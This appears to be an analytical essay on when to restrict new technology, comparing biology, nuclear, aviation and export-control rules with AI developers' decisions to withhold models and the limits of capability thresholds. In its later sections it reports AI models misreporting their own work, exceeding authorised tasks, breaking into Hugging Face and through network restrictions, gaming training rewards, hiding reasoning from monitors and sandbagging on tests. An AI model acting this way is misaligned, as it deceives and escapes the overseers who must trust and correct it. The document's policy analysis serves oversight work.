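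The version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1999 has eight criteria for when an operator needs approval for a change. Most concern degree, such as more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the report already covers. Two concern novelty and require approval if the change could create an accident "of a different type" from any in the report, or if safety equipment could malfunction with a result that the report did not consider. Another applies when the operator departs from the report's method of analysis, so that it can't get a better answer by changing the calculation without approval.

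Someone with enough imagination can think of a new type of accident for almost any change, so NRC-endorsed guidelines from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, count only accidents about as likely as those already in the report. The guidelines treat an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal, and therefore permitted, if it uses up no more than 10% of the gap between the radiation dose the operator currently calculates and the regulatory limit. If the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5, a change may add up to 2. If it adds the full 2, the next may add only 1.8, because the gap has shrunk to 18.

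An operator could still shrink the buffer by making many small changes. Ten in a row, each using the full allowance, would leave about 35% of the original buffer. But the operator could never use up all of it, whereas a company that splits a tenfold gain across minor versions can exceed any fixed level.

Operators first judge for themselves whether a change could create a new type of accident, and they can miss one if their analysis is flawed. At San Onofre in California, Southern California Edison replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011 and made most of the design changes under this rule, without seeking approval for the new design as a whole. In January 2012 a tube leaked. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other because of a vibration that the designers' computer model had not predicted. The leak released very little radioactivity and injured nobody, but Edison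 closed the plant for good in 2013.

### Novel features in aircraft

Aircraft makers have to meet published standards, but sometimes they build something the standards don't cover. Under 14 CFR 21.16, if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the existing rules are inadequate or inappropriate for an aircraft because of a "novel or unusual" design feature, it must write special conditions for that aircraft. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules.

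When an aircraft has a novel feature, the FAA sets extra standards for the manufacturer to meet instead of banning the feature. It can do this without showing that the feature is dangerous or making the manufacturer wait for a general revision of the aviation code. The restriction has a clear end, since the aircraft can fly once it meets the extra standards and the rest of the code.

In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions for the Boeing 787's large lithium-ion batteries, because its existing rules had not been written with such batteries in mind. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan, and the FAA grounded the American fleet. Boeing had predicted that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, and the 787s in service had flown fewer than 100,000. If the prediction had been right,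 the chance of two such events in that time would have been at most about one in 20,000. The aircraft returned to service that spring with a redesigned battery system, including a steel enclosure to contain any fire. The FAA had correctly singled out the batteries as novel but accepted a forecast that proved far too optimistic, and it could correct that mistake because it was able to ground every aircraft.

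The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, and the FAA did not recognise how novel it was. Boeing presented MCAS as an extension of an existing system and expanded its powers during development. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA's technical staff would probably have examined MCAS more closely if they had fully known how it worked. A novelty rule depends on the regulator knowing what is new, and manufacturers have a financial reason to describe a new feature as a small change to an old one.

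### A performance limit that kept rising

The US government restricted computer exports to keep powerful machines out of foreign weapons programmes, and measured the machines by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From the mid-1990s it sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to close allies but needed a licence to sell machines above a stated speed to the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

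| Limit announced | Civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. Military buyers faced lower limits, starting at 2,000 MTOPS, until the government merged the two in August 2000. Officials raised the limits because ordinary computers kept overtaking them and a control on a product that anyone can buy elsewhere achieves little, not because they were becoming less worried about weapons. In 1999 Apple advertised that its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, was fast enough to fall under the controls.

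Congress made it harder for export limits to keep up with faster computers. A law passed in 1997 required exporters to notify the government before they sold machines above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, and the president could raise this figure only after giving Congress 180 days' notice. If computer speed doubles every 16 months, it rises by about 30% in 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

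The measure was also becoming a worse guide to the computing power buyers could assemble, because someone who couldn't import one large computer could link many small ones, each below the limit. In 2006 the government replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts high-precision arithmetic and gives more weight to vector processors, a type suited to scientific calculation. The government had to raise the limit repeatedly under the new measure too.

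It is hard to say whether the controls prevented much harm. They did not stop Silicon Graphics from selling four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in 1996 without a licence, for which it later paid a fine. A weapons programme that lacked a fast machine in 1996 could probably have bought or assembled one within a few years. If so, the controls mainly delayed access to such machines, though the delay may still have been worthwhile.

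### Novelty, foresight and numbers compared

| Case | Basis of the restriction | Who judged | How it ended | Feared harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Novelty with a plausible route to disease | Molecular biologists, then NIH | Pause lifted in seven months, rules relaxed from 1979 | None documented by 1995 |
| Pathogen research | Experts' foresight, and since 2026 also results | Researchers, their institutions and funders | First pause ended in 2017; a ban on federal funding now applies | No proven pandemic; the origin of COVID-19 is disputed |
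| Nuclear plants | Novelty and degree, compared with a safety report | Operators, whom the NRC inspects | Case by case, through approval | Equipment failure at San Onofre, nobody injured |
| Aircraft | Novel features that existing standards don't cover | The FAA, with information from manufacturers | When the aircraft meets the special conditions | Battery fires in the 787 |
| Computer exports | A performance number | The president, the Commerce Department and Congress | Limits raised repeatedly, measure replaced in 2006 | Hard to determine |

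The export limits on computers left the least room for argument about individual cases, but they went out of date fastest. Novelty rules lasted longer because engineers can compare a design with a written baseline and add to that baseline as they learn. Novelty alone did not lead to a permanent ban in any of these cases. It led to a pause, a review or an additional standard, and regulators then used evidence of danger to decide what to do next.

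Foresight alone was the weakest basis. The people who judge what to expect may share the researchers' blind spots, and a test based only on foresight doesn't cover a result that has already happened. The 2026 pathogen policy deals with this by treating a dangerous result as a trigger whether or not anyone expected it. It also avoids most false alarms, because only seven kinds of outcome count. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a surprise-based trigger limited to a short list of skills, such as breaking into networks. That trigger might miss the machine-code reader, just as the policy could miss a harmless-looking discovery in a pathogen laboratory.

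### Where the comparison with AI fails

The moratorium of 1974 worked without a law partly because molecular biologists were a small community and most relied on the same funder. As Berg and colleagues noted at Asilomar, the technique had no practical applications yet, so a pause delayed research without reducing anyone's sales. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they are privately funded and compete for customers. A developer that holds back a model, as some have, has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. The American pathogen policy has a similar gap, since it can't stop a privately funded laboratory.

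Biologists and export officials were also controlling physical things. EK2 bacteria were designed to survive only in the laboratory, and a supercomputer in the 1990s was hard to smuggle. But someone who steals a model's weights can copy them and run them anywhere with enough chips, and no one has made a frontier model that works only in the laboratory. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, though, which makes it easier to control than an escaped virus.

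The nuclear and aviation rules depend on a stable baseline, which AI lacks. Most of a power station stays the same when its operator replaces a pump, whereas training a new frontier model can change every weight. Boeing knew about the lithium battery in the 787 because its engineers had chosen it, but the developer in the example learned of the machine-code skill from a test. METR's argument that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk increment is probably AI's closest equivalent to a 50.59 evaluation, because METR started from a model it had already assessed and looked for risky changes. A rule based on this approach would require developers to have something like a safety analysis report, listing the accidents they had considered. If the report already covered criminals using a model to find software flaws, the developer would only have to assess how much the machine-code skill increased that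 risk. If it didn't, the skill could count as introducing a new type of accident, and the launch would then need approval.

Such a report would have to change much faster than the older rules did. NIH's guidelines did not change for two and a half years while the science advanced. At the rates METR estimated in January 2026, the time horizon of AI models would double four to ten times in that period.

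## AI models withheld or restricted, and the reasons given

AI developers have held back their own models since 2019, nearly always without being legally required to. Their stated reasons are the main evidence for why, and some critics don't believe them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in fluent English. It had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor and more than ten times the training text. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published the weights of a small, 124-million-parameter version and withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version.

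OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, almost nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, it looked for misuse of the smaller versions, and outside researchers studied the text they generated. In a survey by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the August version. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model in August, so withholding OpenAI's version from then until November probably provided very little protection.

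Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, attributes the delay to general precaution, because OpenAI did not know what it had built or how text on demand would affect various systems. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, likewise describes it as caution due to ignorance. No other developer has come as close to restricting a model because it was unpredictable. But OpenAI was mostly unsure how people would use fluent text, which is different from finding an ability that its forecasts had missed.

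GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Mowshowitz still thinks the concern was highly reasonable at the time, and this seems right. Releasing the model in stages had little downside, since OpenAI had no commercial product to delay and learned something from each stage. The GPT-2 case is weaker evidence for holding back a model that millions of customers are waiting for.

### The 2023 letter asking for a pause

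In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" and claimed that not even the models' creators could understand or reliably control them.

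The letter explicitly gave unpredictability as a reason for a restriction, but applied that reason to all large models alike. The test for which models to stop was whether they would be more powerful than GPT-4, regardless of any forecasts about them.

No major developer announced a pause in response. Even so, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, so the best public models improved little for longer than the pause the letter had requested. The companies kept training during that time, and society probably got little of the benefit the signatories had hoped for.

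Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the industry to slow down but thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

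Amodei's question is worth asking about any hold. But the letter's signatories also wanted time for developers to agree on shared safety rules and for governments to set up oversight, neither of which required a more capable model to experiment on. Amodei now welcomes more time for public deliberation, which was also a reason to pause in 2023. He also had a commercial interest in the answer, because Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers the same month as the letter.

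### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mowshowitz contrasts this with GPT-2, because Anthropic was worried about something it had seen Mythos do.

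*“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's later statement that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger cyber safeguards. The hold was therefore longer than the public first knew, lasting about four months, roughly two of them after the announcement.

Anthropic also described a "striking leap" in the model's scores over Claude Opus 4.6 and a "step-change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. The article reproduces Anthropic's benchmark results, some of which are below.

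| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known software flaws) | 67% | 83% | Not reported |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 92.8% |

Anthropic restricted the new model because of what it could do to real software, which these benchmarks measure poorly. The largest gain here was in olympiad mathematics, where the model mostly caught up with one that OpenAI had already released, so a restriction based on the size of the gain would have applied to mathematics. On CyberGym, successes rose by about a quarter and failures fell by about half, which is too small a change to trigger a tenfold rule.

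It isn't clear that Mythos broke the trend. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a version of the Epoch index that Anthropic maintains with some private benchmarks added. Earlier Claude models followed a clear line on it, and Mythos scored well above that line. Naam converted the result to Epoch AI's public scale and found that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, since Anthropic was catching up. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic's own trend is the right one for predicting future Claude models. Given Mythos's larger size and the time that had passed, he doesn't consider it a break, though he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively one. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos did not depend on which trend was the right comparison.

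The hold gave defenders a head start, but not complete protection. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the commentator's blog Tech Trenches, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Constantin writes that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. The partners therefore had about six months from the announcement before a rival's model offered similar help to others, which may have been long enough to fix many of the worst flaws.

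### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra on similar grounds but withheld much less of it. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

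The release began two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber capabilities. The restriction is triggered by the level of capability and applies only to cyber. It did not cover Astra's skill at puzzle games, where ARC Prize saw a step-function change.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

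GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable than the model before it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a complex task. This persistence may be related to its faults, since Jain said it is difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

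OpenAI's reason for shelving the model would have been just as strong if its engineers had predicted that it would be less honest than the older one, though they probably did not. Any surprise matters more for the investigation, because OpenAI has to find out what went wrong in training before it can be confident about the next version.

OpenAI has also paused training because of its agents' behaviour. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. The company stopped the agent's training run and temporarily halted similar work with its most capable systems.

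Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. A published trigger for slowing down would make a developer's response to an incident easier to predict, though someone would still have to check that the developer followed through.

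### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The model did not yet exist, so no test of it could have prompted the delay. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

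Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The pause has delayed some launches but evidently has not covered every release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. The company is also moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

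Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In September, as part of his broader argument, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was his belief that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. But Amodei said the purpose of the delay was to finish work on security and alignment, which he thinks needs more time because AI is advancing faster.

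Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some people suspected was another reason for the delay. If this is true, it would be the clearest case of a surprising capability leading to a hold. Anthropic has not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed some of the claims as probably overblown or mistaken. The timing also counts against them because, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the weights from theft. The rumoured breakthrough could have caused the delay only if it had happened weeks before anybody outside heard of it.

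### Employees who think models too powerful to release

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that rapid advances in reasoning had made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

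Some sources think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another option is for the companies to keep frontier models internal and offer outsiders only specific products built on them, for fields such as science and mathematics. Business Today, retelling the Axios report, adds that researchers warn internal testing and use also carry risks.

They were mainly concerned about control. A more capable model gets better at earning its training rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers have relied on a model's written reasoning to catch this cheating, but the sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

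An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed some pretraining for security reasons. In the replies Axios printed, neither spokesperson said whether the employees are right about the models.

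The accounts from two dozen sources are useful evidence of a serious debate, but much weaker evidence about the models themselves. Outsiders can't tell how many employees share the view, which models they mean or what the tests found. The sources could also be a small and unusually worried minority at two large companies. Their claims about cheating and hidden reasoning are at least consistent with what OpenAI said publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra.

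### Whether to believe the stated reasons

Tech Trenches argues that withholding models is a form of marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. The blog traces this pattern from GPT-2, whose research team Amodei led, to the delay Anthropic announced eleven days after its shares began trading. It notes that each warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits it can't prove anyone planned this. A company that releases a model every month or two will often publish a warning near a launch by chance.

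Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they closed 15.9% higher. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

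Some stated reasons deserve more trust than others. OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was embarrassing, since few customers would want an agent that misreports its own work. A company seeking publicity would more likely say its model was too intelligent. Anthropic's reason for limiting Mythos Preview was flattering, but outsiders could partly check it. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic because it had found real flaws and persuaded the largest technology and security firms to cooperate, and because a false claim would quickly have backfired.

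Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos may be true without being the only one. R&D World suggests that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision, since a company short of chips gives up less revenue by restricting access. The article also reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute criticized Anthropic for not comparing Mythos with conventional tools for finding software flaws, and for not saying how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. These omissions make it harder to judge how much Mythos added to what attackers could already do.

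The delayed training run is the hardest case to check because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone will decide when it is satisfied. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a stock-market filing carries legal risk. Outside evaluators working inside the company could provide better evidence, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised.

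Scepticism can also come from people who think the companies are too slow to hold back. After Anthropic called in June for a way to coordinate a slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't consider the call genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. The magazine's article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* also notes that the proposal was short on specifics. Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If commercial pressure distorts these decisions, it probably leads companies to release dangerous models more often than to withhold harmless ones, because most of their income depends on releasing models.

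### How often a jump or a surprise was the reason

Developers made five main decisions, about GPT-2, Mythos Preview, the two versions of Astra and Anthropic's next model. Only the decision about GPT-2 relied heavily on uncertainty about what would happen, and no developer gave the size of a gain as its main reason. Anthropic advertised Mythos as a leap, but would have had the same reason to restrict the model's hacking ability if that ability had grown slowly.

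A sudden gain may still have mattered indirectly, because it can leave developers with a model that is ready before its safeguards are. Something like this may have happened with Mythos, which Anthropic had for about four months before it considered its cyber protections strong enough. In that case, the stated reason for withholding the model would be the unfinished safeguards, even though Anthropic might not have needed to withhold it if the gain had been smaller.

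In the table, "main" marks the primary stated reason for a restriction, and "also" marks an additional one. "Mentioned" means that somebody described the feature but did not give it as a separate reason.

| Case | Level of capability | Size of gain | Unpredictability | Observed behaviour | Unfinished safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Also | – | Main | – | – |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Also | – | Main | – | Also |
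| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Main | Mentioned | – | – | Also |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Main | – | – | – | Also |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | – | – | – | Main | – |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | – | – | – | Main | Also |
| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | – | Mentioned | – | – | Main |
| Employees quoted by Axios, 2026 | Also | Mentioned | Mentioned | Main | Also |

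## Why thresholds are hard to apply when capability jumps

Anthropic could hold Mythos back until its cyber protections were ready because it knew what the model could do. A capability threshold depends on the developer learning what a model can do early enough to act. If a model is well below the threshold at one test and well above it at the next, the developer has a dangerous model and no safeguard ready.

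### Passing a line between two tests

Suppose a developer promises to have strong protection against theft in place before any of its models reaches a time horizon of 8 hours. Its last test showed 3 hours. The horizon doubles every 4 months, which is between two of the rates METR estimated in January 2026, and the developer tests every 6 months. Its models will reach the line after

4 × log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 5.7 months

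The next test, at 6 months, will show about 8.5 hours, so the developer will find out roughly ten days late. The delay would hardly matter if the developer could install the protection in a week, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) warned that many safeguards, such as stronger security, need lead time.

The usual answer is a safety buffer, with a warning level below the line. If capability grows smoothly,

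warning level = line / 2^(months between tests / months to double)

In the example, the warning level is 8 / 2^1.5, or about 2.8 hours. A model that scores just under 2.8 hours at one test will score just under 8 hours at the next. The developer should therefore have started work on the protection after the 3-hour result. If the protection takes 3 months to build, those months are added to the 6 between tests, and the warning level falls to 1.7 hours.

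Jumps require a much larger buffer. If one release can bring a fourfold gain, the warning level can't be higher than 2 hours, even if nothing else improves between tests. If the fourfold gain can come on top of six months of ordinary growth, the limit falls to about 42 minutes.

| Largest total gain between tests | Warning level | How long before the 8-hour line a smooth trend would reach it |
|---|---|---|
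| 2.8 times (smooth growth) | 2.8 hours | 6 months |
| 4 times | 2 hours | 8 months |
| 10 times | 48 minutes | 13 months |
| 60 times | 8 minutes | 24 months |

The last row uses the gain in the best score on ARC-AGI-3 between March and July 2026. If a company released a model every two months and no jump ever came, about twelve models in a row would set off the warning before one reached the threshold. The warning would therefore provide almost no information about any particular model. The company might as well require the safeguard for every frontier model, which could be reasonable if the safeguard is easy to apply, but then it doesn't need a threshold.

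Testing more often helps a lot when capability grows smoothly. With monthly tests, the warning level in the example rises from 2.8 hours to 6.7. It helps less with a jump that comes from a single training run, unless the developer also tests the model partway through. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, explained that testing partway through is hard because serious tests take time and probably require finetuning. An unfinished model may also do badly because it hasn't been through the later stages of training.

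A late discovery does less damage if it comes before anyone relies on the model. When OpenAI found in August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was already adding stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that later that month a significant number of paused research projects had yet to meet the new standard. The safeguards were late, and the visible harm was mostly delay, but the weights already existed and could have been stolen before the release.

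A large enough jump could also take a model past two thresholds at once. Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, which the company defined one at a time. The policy described level 3, and Anthropic promised to write the tests for level 4 before training a level-3 model. If a model had gone straight from level 2 to level 4, no one would yet have defined the tests or safeguards for it. The policy had an emergency procedure, though, for a model that passed the next level during training. Staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of security would decide whether to delete them.

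OpenAI's second framework, from April 2025, had a similar gap. It had two levels, High and Critical, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework did not yet specify the responses to Critical. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might have reached Critical and was rewriting the framework.

### Retesting after each rise in effective compute

Early company policies tried to limit how far a model could advance between tests. They tied the tests to effective compute, so that faster development would bring more frequent testing.

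| Policy | Growth in effective compute before a retest | Other occasions for a test | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months | 6 times |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | No multiple given |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Every 3 months of finetuning progress | At least 6 times |

Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, the companies' testing rules would have required six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, in addition to any tests required for other reasons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described its testing intervals as an aim rather than a firm commitment.

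Anthropic made its buffer larger than its testing interval to leave some room for training to continue while evaluators worked. A model that just missed the warning level would have at most a sixth of the effective compute at which danger began, and by the next test it could have two-thirds. Google DeepMind's minimum buffer left no such room, because a model that just missed the warning level could already be at the danger threshold when the next test began.

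These calculations assume that a skill grows roughly in step with effective compute, but emergent abilities don't. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as loss, but loss barely changed at OpenAI during the shift to reasoning models. Under a rule based on loss, developers would have had to rely on tests scheduled by calendar to detect that shift.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz thought that OpenAI's approach of learning from each release had big advantages, but worried that it could fail in "exactly the most dangerous situations where something discontinuous happens". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its case that the risk from misaligned models is low.

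All three companies have since replaced these policies. The third version of Anthropic's policy includes periodic risk reports, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes as giving an overall picture every three to six months. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) mentions a worry that, under this more flexible approach, risk could rise gradually without any single event setting off an alarm. OpenAI's 2025 framework tied safeguards to its two capability levels.

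The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, called for regular tests and for a test of any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Such an increase would therefore lead to a test rather than a restriction. Under the 2026 version, the company may test more often or change its warning levels if progress is too fast for the existing buffer. It may also change a warning level after a false alarm, when a model has set it off but still seems far from dangerous. Some of this freedom is necessary, because a warning that every model sets off is useless. But the company that decides whether an alarm was false is also the one that would have to slow down. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

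A developer can also act on a forecast. OpenAI's 2023 framework applied its rules to models that had reached a level and to models that the company expected to reach it. In November 2026, Anthropic did something similar with its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that based the decision on "what we expect from future models". According to a document dated the day before, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Acting early works well when progress is fast but steady, but it is of little use against a jump that nobody forecast.

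### When the test result is too low

The buffer calculation uses the 3-hour result as the model's limit, but testers may not have found the best the model can do. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could truly establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. One source of error is safety training, which may make the model refuse a dangerous task it can do.

Capability can also rise after the test. OpenAI's 2023 framework describes a team that discovers a much more effective way to prompt its models, so that a model still in training suddenly seems likely to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The software around a model can affect its capability just as much, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

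Heim and Koessler estimate that such enhancements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is a particular problem for the early policies. Anthropic's buffer was sixfold, so an enhancement near the top of that range could far exceed it without a new training run. The company tried to limit the problem by retesting every three months and by counting improvements that cost less than 1% of the original training. If a developer publishes the weights, though, other people can keep improving the model whether or not anyone retests it.

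These errors multiply. Suppose testers bring out only two-thirds of the model's true time horizon, and better tools later double it. The buffer must then cover

2.8 × 1.5 × 2 ≈ 8.5

and the warning level for the 8-hour line drops to about 57 minutes. (The true figure might be higher, because the doubling time may already include some of the gain from better tools.)

Saturated benchmarks cause a different problem because they can't measure how far a model's abilities extend beyond them. If the longest task in a test takes people 8 hours and a model completes every task, its horizon could be 9 hours or 90. Karnofsky pointed out that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. If progress is gradual, evaluators can build a harder test while models still fail parts of the current one. After a jump, a model that failed the easy test may pass every available test, and a harder one may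 take months to build.

Even an unsaturated test may be too imprecise to show which side of the threshold a model is on. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 8-hour threshold. A cautious developer could act once the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. For Opus 4.6, the upper end was 5.5 times the central estimate of 12 hours. If that ratio held for weaker models, the developer would have to act at a central estimate of about 1.5 hours, even without allowing for growth.

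The hardest case is a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warned of this in 2023, and acknowledged in its August 2026 report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model sandbagged and then stopped, its capabilities would seem to jump even if they had grown smoothly. A wider buffer doesn't help much, because a model can deliberately score below the warning level wherever it is set. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals as well as its answers. This might help them tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is holding back, though the methods would have to work on a model that may be trying to mislead them.

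### Splitting one advance into small releases

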